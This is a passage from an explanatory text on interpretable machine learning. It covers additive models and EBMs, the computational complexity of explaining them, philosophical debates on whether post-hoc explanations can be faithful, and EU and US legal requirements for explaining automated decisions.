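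The number of plots can be a bigger problem than their shape. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. A doctor who spent a minute on each term's plot would need about 74 hours. They explained the model's predictions for three patients instead of showing the whole model. They still consider it intelligible, because often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. But a doctor who reads the model this way gets explanations of single predictions, as with a neural network. The scores are exactly what each term contributes to the prediction, but a fault like the asthma term could easily go unnoticed because nobody opens most of the plots.

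EBMs are especially prone to this because they normally include a curve for every feature, even a useless one. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, propose a way to remove terms after training. They use the lasso to fit a linear model that predicts the outcome from the terms' contributions. They then multiply each curve or heat map by its weight in the linear model and delete those with a weight of zero. On data from 1,822 patients with the nerve disease ALS, this reduced an EBM from 379 terms to 19 with little change in the error. They chose the strength of the lasso penalty using the same patients on whom they measured that error, so the result is probably slightly optimistic.

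Removing features before training can reduce performance more. Hegselmann and colleagues used only 34 features so that doctors could review the model in a reasonable time. Its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a GA2M that used 714 features.

Koike's remedy is to use simpler shapes. In his model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, three smooth hills or valleys replace all the curves and heat maps. For one passenger, the log-odds of survival are −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92, or a probability of about 13%. Almost all of this total comes from the −2.012, which is a valley for adults in the lower class. But simpler shapes can be less accurate. On Californian house prices, a version with 15 hills and valleys had an error of 0.589, compared with 0.550 for an EBM without feature pairs and 0.462 for one with them.

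Another remedy is to make a curve monotone, so that it can only rise or only fall. This removes every kink, but almost all the users in the Rosenberger study disliked models with a monotone curve for wind speed. They were divided over models with monotone curves for both wind speed and temperature. A monotone curve is also wrong where the real relationship changes direction. For example, people may cycle more as the weather warms but less when it is very hot.

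### What smoothing can hide

Simpler curves are easier to read partly because they leave out detail, but that detail can reveal faults in the data, as it did for the filled-in lung measurements in intensive care. The spike at 38 was a sign that someone had filled in missing ages. A monotone age curve would have had no spike, so even an alert data scientist could not have spotted the problem in that plot. If a developer of the pneumonia model had required every disease to raise the predicted risk or leave it unchanged, the asthma term would probably have been close to zero. Patients with asthma would have been safer, but nobody would have learned that the recorded deaths reflected treatment as well as illness, or thought to ask about chest pain.

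But not every bump is a clue. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the age curve jumped at 67 and 86 and fell after 100. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the data. The fall after 100 is probably an accident, since the model had very few patients that old to learn from. Error bars can help identify unreliable bumps where data are scarce, but a data fault that affects many patients, such as the filled-in ages, can produce a spike with narrow error bars.

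A sensible compromise is to inspect a detailed model first, investigate its odd shapes, and then train a simpler model for use. The simpler model must make the predictions, because if a hospital smooths only the plots and keeps using the detailed model, the plots no longer accurately show how that model makes predictions.

### Reading a curve as cause and effect

Even a smooth and faithful curve can mislead someone deciding how to treat a patient, because it shows how the prediction changes with a feature's value, not what would happen to the patient if someone changed that feature.

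Most patients in the pneumonia model's data had a recorded blood urea nitrogen of 0, which usually meant that nobody had run the test, and the model's curve gave them a lower risk. This makes sense as a prediction, because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. But cancelling a sick patient's test would lower the predicted risk without making the patient any healthier. Similarly, large doses of chemotherapy drugs raised one patient's predicted chance of returning to hospital, probably because the patient had a serious cancer. The plots are therefore no reason to stop the treatment.

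A causal reading is also unreliable because a curve, like the weight on vaccination in the flu model, depends on which other features the model includes. In the invented hospital, 6.5% of patients with asthma died, compared with 10% of other patients. But among patients who didn't receive intensive care, the death rates were 20% with asthma and 10% without, so asthma would raise the predicted risk if the model also had a feature for intensive care. Both models would describe the data correctly, but the one with the added feature couldn't help a hospital decide whom to admit, because nobody knows yet whether a new patient will receive intensive care.

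Readers easily supply causal stories. One data scientist in the Kaur study approved of a model partly because it predicted higher incomes for widowed people, "since they are more likely to inherit assets". Another found a sensible story about education and marriage in an explanation whose feature names the researchers had scrambled. Both were looking at SHAP plots, but readers may be even more tempted to interpret a curve causally, because it shows the prediction at every other value of the feature and so seems to show what would happen if the feature changed.

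A hospital could measure how intensive care affects patients with asthma by randomly assigning some to go without it. But Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical, so developers mostly have to use records of treatment that doctors chose for other reasons.

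## How hard it is to answer questions about an additive model

Some questions about a model require calculation rather than looking at its plots. A doctor might ask which facts about a patient guarantee the model's decision, or how few of them would have to change to reverse it. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues examine whether a computer can answer such questions efficiently when the model is additive. It sometimes can, depending on the question, the inputs and the kind of curve the model uses.

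Their results use three terms from the theory of computation. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

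Bassan and colleagues' main questions are:

- **Smallest sufficient set**: what is the smallest set of features that guarantees this decision, whatever values the others take?
- **Smallest reversing change**: what is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision?
- **Shapley value**: what is a feature's score for this case?
- **Redundancy**: is there any case at all in which changing this feature would change the decision?

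### A sufficient set for one patient

Suppose the hospital flags patients for extra care if their log-odds of death are at least −2.0, a probability of about 12%. The elderly patient from the worked example has log-odds of −1.3, so the sum can fall by 0.7 before the patient loses the flag.

| Feature | Contribution | Lowest point of the curve | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +1.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
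| Blood pressure | +0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Asthma | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The log-odds could fall to −3.5 if age were free to take any value, and to −2.5 if blood pressure were. Only asthma can be left free, because this patient already has the lower of its two contributions. Age and blood pressure are therefore the smallest sufficient set, and the model flags anyone with the same age and blood pressure, with or without asthma.

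The same table gives the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, meaning the one that alters the fewest features. Normal blood pressure alone would remove the flag, so one feature is enough. A younger age would also remove it, and this counts as an equally small change even though the patient can't change their age.

### Why sorting is enough

Because the falls in an additive model add up, a group of features can be left free if the sum of each feature's largest fall is no more than the margin. Freeing the features with the smallest of these falls first frees as many as possible, since replacing a free feature with one that has a smaller fall never breaks the guarantee. To find the fewest features whose change would reverse the prediction, the computer starts with the largest falls instead.

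The order in which features are freed affects the size of the sufficient set. Suppose the margin is 0.7 and three features have falls of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Freeing the features with the smallest falls first frees the last two and leaves a sufficient set of one feature. An analyst who freed the first feature instead would have to keep the other two, so the set would be twice as large as necessary even though neither feature could be dropped from it. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that, for a linear classifier, finding a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped takes only about as much time as sorting a list.

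This argument fails when features interact. If a model multiplies two bits and both are 0, changing either one leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. Their separate effects don't determine the effect of changing both, so a computer may have to try every set of features.

The argument also requires the guarantee to hold for every combination of values, including combinations no patient could have. If it covered only realistic patients, the free features might not all reach their lowest points together, and their separate falls could no longer simply be added. *Hard to Explain* (2024) therefore argues that the difficulty of explaining a model should be judged by the distribution of the data as well as the type of model.

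### What Bassan and colleagues found

In this summary, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-hard or coNP-hard. CoNP-hardness is the equivalent of NP-hardness for problems in which a computer can quickly check a counterexample rather than a solution.

| Values of each feature | Curves | Sufficient set, reversing change | Redundancy | Shapley value of the sum | Shapley value of the decision |
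|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list | Any | Easy | Hard | Easy | #P-hard |
| Integers in a huge range | Splines | Easy | Hard | Easy | #P-hard |
| Any number in a range | Splines | Easy | Easy | Easy | #P-hard |
| Either kind of range | Neural networks or tree ensembles | Hard | Hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Sorting requires finding the lowest or highest point of each curve. If a feature has a short list of values, a computer can try them all. A spline consists of simple polynomial pieces, and calculus gives the extremes of each piece. A neural network with one input can be much more complicated. In their proof, Bassan and colleagues construct one that extracts the binary digits of its input, so that a single number with 100 binary digits acts as 100 yes-or-no inputs. Finding an extreme of that network's curve can require solving a logic puzzle with 100 unknowns.

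Checking whether a feature is redundant is hard for a different reason. In the hospital's model, asthma affects the flag only if the contributions from age and blood pressure total at least 0.9 but less than 1.4. With two other features, it is easy to check whether any combination of values gives a total in that range. With fifty, a computer may have to search a vast number of combinations to find one. Continuous features with smooth curves make the search unnecessary, because their total takes every value between its lowest and highest. Any feature whose curve isn't flat then affects some decision, unless the model gives everyone the same decision.

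### Shapley values of a decision

A feature's Shapley value for the model's sum is the height of its centred curve, so computing it takes only one average per feature. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. For a decision, coded 1 for a flagged patient and 0 for anyone else, that average is the share of patients the model flags. Computing it exactly means counting the combinations of contributions that reach the threshold, which cannot be done one curve at a time. Even for the probabilities from a logistic regression, the average and the Shapley values can both be intractable. When features are correlated, Shapley values can be intractable for trivial classifiers.

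Rounding the contributions makes the counting manageable. Suppose a model has 30 features, each contributing between −2 and 2. If the hospital rounds the contributions to the nearest 0.01, their sum can take only 12,001 values. A computer can add one feature at a time and record how likely each total is, without recording which combinations produced it. This takes about 144 million steps, whereas 30 features with 1,024 bins each have about 10^90 combinations. The same method can find which totals are possible and so determine whether a feature is redundant.

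Bassan and colleagues recommend rounding for this purpose. But 30 rounding errors of up to 0.005 can change a sum by as much as 0.15, enough to change a borderline decision. The answers are therefore exact only for the rounded model, so the hospital should use that model to make its decisions.

### An error about EBMs

The last row of the table doesn't hold for EBMs. In the paper's appendix, each tree ensemble in an EBM splits a single feature at thresholds. If the trees for age contain 5,000 splits in total, the age curve has at most 5,001 steps, and a computer can find the curve's extremes by listing them all. The appendix also proves that sufficient sets and reversing changes are easy to find whenever the extremes of each curve are easy to find. Both must therefore be easy to find for EBMs, even if age can take any value in a range.

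The proof of the opposite result encodes a logic puzzle in the binary digits of an integer x, and uses the test "x is at least 2^j" to read one digit. But this test doesn't determine the digit, since 4 is at least 2 and its binary form, 100, has a 0 in the twos place.

The proof that the Shapley value of an EBM's sum is #P-hard also fails. It relies on converting EBMs into neural additive models, which shows that neural additive models are at least as hard to explain as EBMs, not the reverse. The average height of an EBM's curve is quick to calculate once its steps are listed, if the probability of each step is known. Redundancy and the Shapley value of a decision remain hard for EBMs because the difficulty comes from combining the curves.

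### Comparison with other models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a simple linear classifier, NP-hard for a decision tree and harder still for a neural network. A network has exponentially many sets to consider, and even checking one is hard. For an additive model with short lists of values, finding the set is as easy as for the linear classifier, so the additive form has a large advantage over an ordinary network on this question.

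The result for decision trees suggests some caution about treating such rankings as measures of transparency. The features on a patient's path through a tree are always sufficient, and anyone can read them off, even though finding the smallest sufficient set is hard. Conversely, a computer can easily sort 10,000 features, but nobody could take in a model with 10,000 curves.

A question about a single prediction can be harder to answer than one about the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) finds that for decision trees and neural networks, the smallest set of features that is enough to determine the prediction in every case is easier to find than the smallest set for one case. For linear models, the smallest set for one case is easier to find.

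According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), small ensembles of decision trees can be explained efficiently, but large ones are intractable to explain even if every tree is tiny. An EBM contains many tiny trees but avoids this problem because all the trees that make up a given curve use the same feature.

Bassan and colleagues also list Shapley values as #P-hard for tree ensembles that predict a number, which looks like another mistake. *Hard to Explain* notes that the Shapley values of a single decision tree can be computed in polynomial time. Shapley values are additive, so for a weighted sum of trees they are the weighted sum of each tree's values, which can also be computed in polynomial time. An EBM therefore has no fundamental advantage over ordinary boosted trees here, although its scores are much simpler to compute.

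### Proving it for real networks

People can still explain the neural additive models they train, despite the hardness result. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier, a program that can prove a network's output stays above a given level for every input in a range. They narrow down the lowest output of each subnetwork until they can rank the features by how far their contributions can fall, then search the sorted list for the smallest sufficient set. Their guarantee is weaker than the one in the worked example because it only covers free features that stay within a fixed distance of their actual values.

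On breast cancer data, their sets had 4.0 features on average, compared with 16.6 for a method that tried to remove features in the order they were listed. Finding the sets took 36 seconds instead of 635. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applicants, the sets were also smaller (5.6 features instead of 15.6) but took longer to find (318 seconds instead of 146).

Plotting the curves from sampled points was much faster but unreliable. When the researchers replaced the verifier's proofs with 1,000 evenly spaced points, the method took about 7 seconds on HELOC, but the verifier could confirm only 25% of the resulting sets as sufficient, and 31% on another credit dataset. Some failures may reflect the verifier's time limits or numerical tolerances. Still, gaps between sampled points seem to matter more for a guarantee than for a plot, since one missed dip can reverse a decision.

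Adding interactions makes the problem harder again. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard as for an ordinary neural network, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per term. They prove this for some limit, which may be greater than two, so the result doesn't by itself show that pairs are enough to cause the problem.

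They also show that the problem is manageable if features interact only within small, separate clusters. If age and blood pressure interact but neither interacts with asthma, a computer can treat age and blood pressure as one component and work out the largest fall from freeing either or both. The falls of different clusters then add up as before. On HELOC, this method produced sets containing 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for two methods that removed features one at a time. But clusters can grow quickly. The bicycle model with seven heat maps for the hour of the day has a cluster of at least eight features, which alone gives at least 256 sets to check.

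### A few dozen features

A hardness proof rules out a method that is fast for every model, however large or contrived, but a particular hospital's model may still be easy to explain. For example, an EBM with 30 features, no pairwise terms and 1,024 bins per feature contains at most 30,720 contributions. A computer can read them all, find the lowest point of each curve and sort 30 numbers almost instantly.

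A neural additive model of ordinary size is far from the worst case. If age is recorded in whole years, running its subnetwork once for each age finds the exact lowest point. For a continuous feature, a subnetwork with layers of 64, 64 and 32 ordinary units produces a curve made of straight pieces. Each unit can add at most one bend to each piece it receives, so the curve has at most 65 × 65 × 33, or about 139,000, pieces, and a computer could check them all. The number of pieces can grow exponentially only if the network gets deeper.

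Shapley values of a decision are harder to compute exactly, but an estimate is often enough. A computer can put the features in a random order, fill in those not yet revealed with a random patient's values and record how revealing asthma changes the flag. Each result is −1, 0 or 1, so the average of 10,000 independent trials has a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features the model has.

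## What an explanation of a prediction has to do

A computer can find a patient's smallest sufficient set by sorting a list, but whether that set explains the prediction is a separate question. The answer depends on what people want from an explanation, and they may want any of five things:

- **Faithfulness**: does the explanation match what the model computes?
- **What-if questions**: can a reader use it to work out the model's output for different inputs?
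- **Contrast**: does it answer "why this output rather than that one?"
- **Grasp**: can the person who receives it understand and use it?
- **Truth about the world**: does it show why patients die or borrowers default?

The table applies these tests to four candidates. The additive model has no interactions, and the neural network comes with its weights and permission to run it.

| Test | LIME fit | Shapley values | Additive model's plots | Neural network |
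|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Roughly, near the case | Exact, for the quantity they define | Exact | Exact |
| What-if questions | Small changes, roughly | No | Any change | Any change, by running it |
| Contrast | Weak | Only with the average | With any other case | Only by running more cases |
| Grasp | Usually | Often misread | Yes, if there are few plots | No |
| Truth about the world | Not alone | Not alone | Not alone | Not alone |

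An explanation has to be more than faithful. A neural network's weights are a perfectly faithful account of its computation, because they are the computation, but they explain nothing to a doctor. The doctor can also change a patient's age and run the network again to see exactly how the prediction changes, but that result covers only one patient and one change. With an additive model, the doctor can read the answer from the plots for any patient and any combination of changes.

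Shapley values fail this test for the reason that Bilodeau and colleagues proved, and a LIME fit helps only with small changes.

### Why this patient rather than that one

Suppose a doctor asks why the hospital's model flagged the elderly patient, whose log-odds are −1.3, but not another, whose log-odds are −2.6. The other patient's contributions are +0.2 for age, +0.1 for blood pressure and +0.1 for not having asthma. The doctor can subtract these from the elderly patient's contributions. Age accounts for 1.0 of the difference, blood pressure for 0.8 and asthma for −0.5, which add up to 1.3.

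The same subtraction can go wrong with Shapley values when features interact. In the model that multiplies two fair bits, x1 and x2 have scores of 3/8 and 3/8 for the case (1, 1), and 1/8 and −3/8 for the case (1, 0). Subtracting them gives x1 a quarter of the credit for the difference in output, although x1 is the same in both cases, because the scores for each case are relative to the average rather than to the other case. The analyst can recompute the scores for (1, 1) with (1, 0) as the comparison, which correctly gives x1 a score of 0, but every new pair of cases needs a new calculation.

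An answer can also sound like an explanation without describing the model. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. For example, a bank could justify rejecting an applicant by pointing to their low income, even if its model had rejected them for a different reason. The applicant would easily understand this justification, but it would be unfaithful to the model.

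### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation because an explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box redundant, and one that doesn't always match is sometimes wrong. Rudin prefers to call the output of these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

People still make this argument. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, Guillaud (2026) approvingly quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who restates the dilemma and writes that nobody has resolved it yet. Kayser-Bril thinks legislators could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He sees the obstacle as commercial, because nobody will pay for a model made of a few conditions they could apply in their heads.

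Rudin's example of such a product is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. Rudin would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems hard to object to, since it would show how much accuracy the black box adds.

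The dilemma itself is less convincing, because an explanation can agree with the black box in every case it covers without covering every case. A bank might use a verifier to prove that its network rejects everyone with a certain income and debt, whatever their other features. That statement would always be true, but nobody could use it to decide about other applicants. Even with a true statement of this kind for every past applicant, the network would remain a black box for new ones. This possibility is missing from Kayser-Bril's version, in which a system whose explanations are always right is no longer a black box.

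However, a true statement can leave out too much to be useful. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both may correctly show which part of the image the network relies on, but neither shows how the network uses it. So someone explaining a large network has to choose between partial statements that are always true and fuller accounts that are sometimes false.

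### Useful falsehoods

Philosophers have mostly defended the fuller accounts. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that a LIME model computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. Critics conclude that such a model can't provide real understanding, and some call what it provides "fool's gold". Fleisher replies that, by the same reasoning, much of science couldn't provide real understanding either.

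Scientists use idealisations, which deliberately misrepresent the thing they study. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact. They do, but a student who learns the law still understands gases better. A more extreme example is a model of why vampire bats share their meals with unsuccessful hunters. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it still helps explain how sharing could have evolved.

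Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods serve a similar purpose. They make the model simple enough to follow, and treating unimportant features as having exactly zero influence shows the user what to ignore. In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The classifier was not linear, but a developer who saw the explanation learned something true and important about it.

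Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but doubts that LIME and SHAP succeed as idealisations. On one influential theory, an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this condition at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions between molecules hardly matter. In 2021 the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution that did not meet it. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, so farms got a disproportionate share of the blame.

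Sullivan turns this theory into rules that an explanation can satisfy or violate. One requires the explanation model to give the same output as the black box for every input. Under another, called elimination, removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant must not change the black box's decision. A looser version of either rule has to hold only with high probability.

In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly. But researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the most important feature, which suggests that these methods wouldn't reliably pass such a test. Exact Shapley values can fail too. In the example with two binary inputs from Marques-Silva and colleagues, x1 has a Shapley value of 0 for the case (1, 1), even though changing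 x1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5.

What-if explanations have the same problem. Their supporters say that a statement such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" can't be false, because it comes from running the black box itself. But Sullivan points out that someone still has to choose which of many such statements to show, and that choice implies that the change is the relevant one.

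Sullivan's approach seems better than accepting or rejecting every falsehood. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas a loan applicant with a list of LIME scores doesn't know whether the list is reliable for their case. The purpose of the explanation also matters. Sullivan suggests that a probably correct explanation may be good enough for finding bugs, while a user may want the actual reason for a decision. Fleisher makes a similar concession. If a bank owes a rejected applicant a reason, that reason has to be what drove the decision. Idealisation is therefore a better defence of LIME as a tool for developers than as an answer to the applicant.

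Two other works relax the demand that explanations be true more generally. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) argues that this demand is impossible to meet for many models and that research should aim at understanding instead. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are both simplifications, which are useful if people know where they depart from the truth.

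An additive model that a hospital uses may misrepresent its patients, but the model's plots don't misrepresent how it makes predictions. Using a LIME model to explain a neural network adds a second possible error, because the LIME model can misrepresent the network, which may itself misrepresent the patients.

### Grasping the form before the plots

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) starts from models that people already consider interpretable and asks why they do. Räz separates understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* it. A doctor who knows how the predicted risk varies with age understands something of the model. If the doctor then uses the model to learn why old patients die, they are trying to understand with it, and their success depends on how well the model represents the world.

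Räz examines only one part of understanding a model, which is understanding the function that the trained model computes. Someone understands this function if they know how the output depends on the inputs, even if they know nothing about the training or the internal steps. Räz considers this necessary but not sufficient for a fuller understanding. People can't ask why a model behaves as it does, or challenge its predictions, until they know what it predicts. An explanation of one prediction doesn't provide an understanding of the function, because the function covers every case.

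Räz looks for practical signs that someone grasps a function, such as being able to work out how changing an input changes the output, or to anticipate the model's behaviour without calculating. People come to grasp an additive model by first understanding its form, a sum in which each feature appears once, and then looking at the plots to see what each term contributes.

The order matters because a partial dependence plot of a black box can look exactly like an additive model's curve. A reader has to know the model's form to tell whether the curve applies to everyone. This may be part of why so many data scientists in the Kaur study misread the plots, since a person can look at a curve without thinking about the sum it belongs to.

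People understand other models differently. They understand a small decision tree by seeing how it divides the cases into groups and what it predicts for each. Räz concludes that interpretability is not one property, but names four things that generally reduce it: more features, a larger model, more complicated curves, and more complicated interactions. Neural networks usually do badly on all four. The four don't combine into a single score. A small tree can contain interactions among many features and still be easy to follow, because each interaction is a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

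Multivariate adaptive regression splines show how the four can trade off. This method builds a model from lines with a single bend and from products of such lines. It can represent interactions, which an ordinary additive model can't, but its curves are simpler, so neither model is more interpretable in every respect.

### What additive models lose against linear ones

In a linear model, raising a feature by one unit changes the output by the same amount everywhere, so a person who knows the effect at one point knows it at every point. Räz notes that this is true only of linear models. An additive model keeps part of this advantage. If raising age from 70 to 71 adds 0.1 to one patient's log-odds, it adds 0.1 for every patient. But raising age from 40 to 41 may add a different amount, whereas in a linear model it would also add 0.1.

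Counting the outputs needed to recover a model gives an idea of the size of this loss. Suppose a model has three features with ten possible values each, and an analyst can see only its log-odds. A linear model requires four outputs, one for a starting case and one for a change in each feature. An additive model requires 28, one for the starting case and nine for each feature. A model with unrestricted interactions requires all 1,000. By this measure, additive models are much closer to linear models than to unrestricted ones, and the difference grows with every added feature.

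The count also shows why LIME suits a linear model so well. A straight line fitted to a linear model near one case describes the whole model. For an additive model, the line gives only the slope of each curve at one point, and for a neural network even those slopes may hold only for patients similar to this one. Räz therefore prefers models that people can understand as a whole to local explanations of black boxes, other things being equal, especially accuracy.

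### Looking inside the network

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what a network's internal parts do. They look for circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a recognisable step of the computation.

A small network that computes exclusive-or shows what such an account adds. One unit outputs x1 − x2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A second unit does the same with x2 − x1, and the network adds the two outputs. The first unit is active only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and the second only when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, so the sum is 1 exactly when the bits differ. For the input (1, 0), the Shapley value of each bit would be 1/4. That is correct, but the account of the two units explains how the network gets all four answers.

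The Kolmogorov–Arnold network for exclusive-or computes the same function by squaring x1 − x2. Both networks give the same outputs in all four cases, so their Shapley values are also the same. A complete table of outputs couldn't tell the networks apart, but a description of their internal parts could. Mechanistic interpretability therefore offers a third kind of explanation. A list of Shapley values describes one output, an additive model's plots describe a function, and a circuit describes how a network computes a function.

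A doctor using a neural additive model doesn't need to know how the network computes its prediction, because the curves are enough. The process matters more when the function is too complicated to draw, but a readable account of the circuits would probably have to leave out a lot too, so the dispute about idealisation in LIME models would arise again for circuits.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that knowing how a network produces a prediction also doesn't help us learn what is true about the world. Scientists in many fields explain a network's predictions hoping to learn about what it predicts. They check that the network is reliable by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the network. Neither check tests whether the network works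 the way the world does. According to Oh and Jin, a circuit-level account is more informative than a list of feature scores, "but it is more informative about the network".

They argue that the gap would remain even with perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness. The two exclusive-or networks support this argument. If some natural process produced the same outcomes, both networks would predict it perfectly, and a researcher could describe each network's circuits with complete accuracy. But the descriptions differ, so at most one could match the steps of the real process, and the predictions would not show which one, if either, did.

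Oh and Jin still think such explanations can suggest hypotheses, but even this use requires outside support, such as existing theory, evidence from systems scientists already understand, or an experiment to test the idea. Without that support, nobody can tell a real cause from a quirk of the training data. They write about opaque models, but the argument also applies to additive models. The pneumonia researchers had a plot that showed exactly how their model used asthma, and they still needed medical knowledge to interpret it.

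### Explaining decisions without revealing the model

A lender may want to explain each decision but keep its model secret. Competitors can copy a model by submitting many invented applications and training their own model on the decisions. Explanations make this easier, because each one can reveal the model's decision for a whole group of applicants. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, propose a method for explaining every rejection faithfully while revealing as little of the model as possible.

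The method works for models made of rules, such as "reject anyone with an income below $5,000". It also works for additive models whose curves consist of steps, if they use few features, because software can convert them into rules. When an applicant meets a rule, the lender reports the rule together with extra conditions that the applicant also meets. The explanation might be "your income is below $5,000 and you are 20 or younger". The algorithm picks the extra conditions so that as few people in the data as possible meet all of them, up to a limit on the explanation's length. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it and reveals nothing new.

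Zhong and colleagues consider these explanations completely faithful, since the model does reject everyone who meets the stated conditions. They add that the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or younger and one for older people without changing any decision. The explanation would then be an exact rule of the model. In terms of the smallest-set problem, the explanation is a sufficient set that is deliberately larger than necessary.

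The explanations do badly on what-if questions. A 20-year-old who received the one above might wait a year and apply again, and the model would reject them again because of their income. The age condition is true of the applicant but makes no difference to the decision. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the rejection, but that wouldn't help this applicant, whose income was the only reason.

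The method, which Rudin helped develop, is also a counterexample to her dilemma. Its explanations always match the model, yet their purpose is to make the model hard to reconstruct. Explanations can therefore be right every time without replacing the model behind them, although the model here is a set of readable rules rather than a neural network.

### What the law requires

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in Recital 71, which is not one of its binding articles. This led to a long academic debate about whether a right to an explanation exists, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) recount in *The explanation dialogues*.

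On February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice largely answered the question of what an explanation of a prediction has to do. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

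This ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful to the model and understandable. One way to meet both requirements is to show how the prediction would change if the data were different. Publishing a neural network's weights would not meet them, and printing an additive model's formula might not either. A lender could read a suitable answer from the additive model's curves, or get one by running a neural network on altered data.

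Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, including credit scoring, but applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties but relies on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

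In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to be specific and to include the main ones, so "your score was too low" isn't enough. The official commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls.

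In an additive model without interactions, the centred contributions are also the Shapley values, and comparing the applicant with all applicants means reporting the lowest ones. Comparing the applicant with those who only just passed is the same calculation with a different reference group. American law thus accepts explanations that don't tell applicants what would have changed the decision. But the commentary also limits the reasons to factors the lender actually scored, so a lender that added an irrelevant age condition to its explanation might have trouble defending it.

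### What legal experts made of the explanations

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge real explanations of decisions by an invented bank, which rejects loan applicants when a random forest gives them a high risk score. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts saw explanations from SHAP and contrastive explanations from two other methods, DiCE and LORE. DiCE shows similar applicants who would have got the opposite decision, while LORE gives a rule that led to the decision and another that would have reversed it.

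The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. How compliant the experts thought an explanation was depended closely on how well it would let people exercise their rights, such as contesting a decision. This favours what-if and contrastive answers in principle, but the mixed results suggest that an answer of the right type isn't enough.

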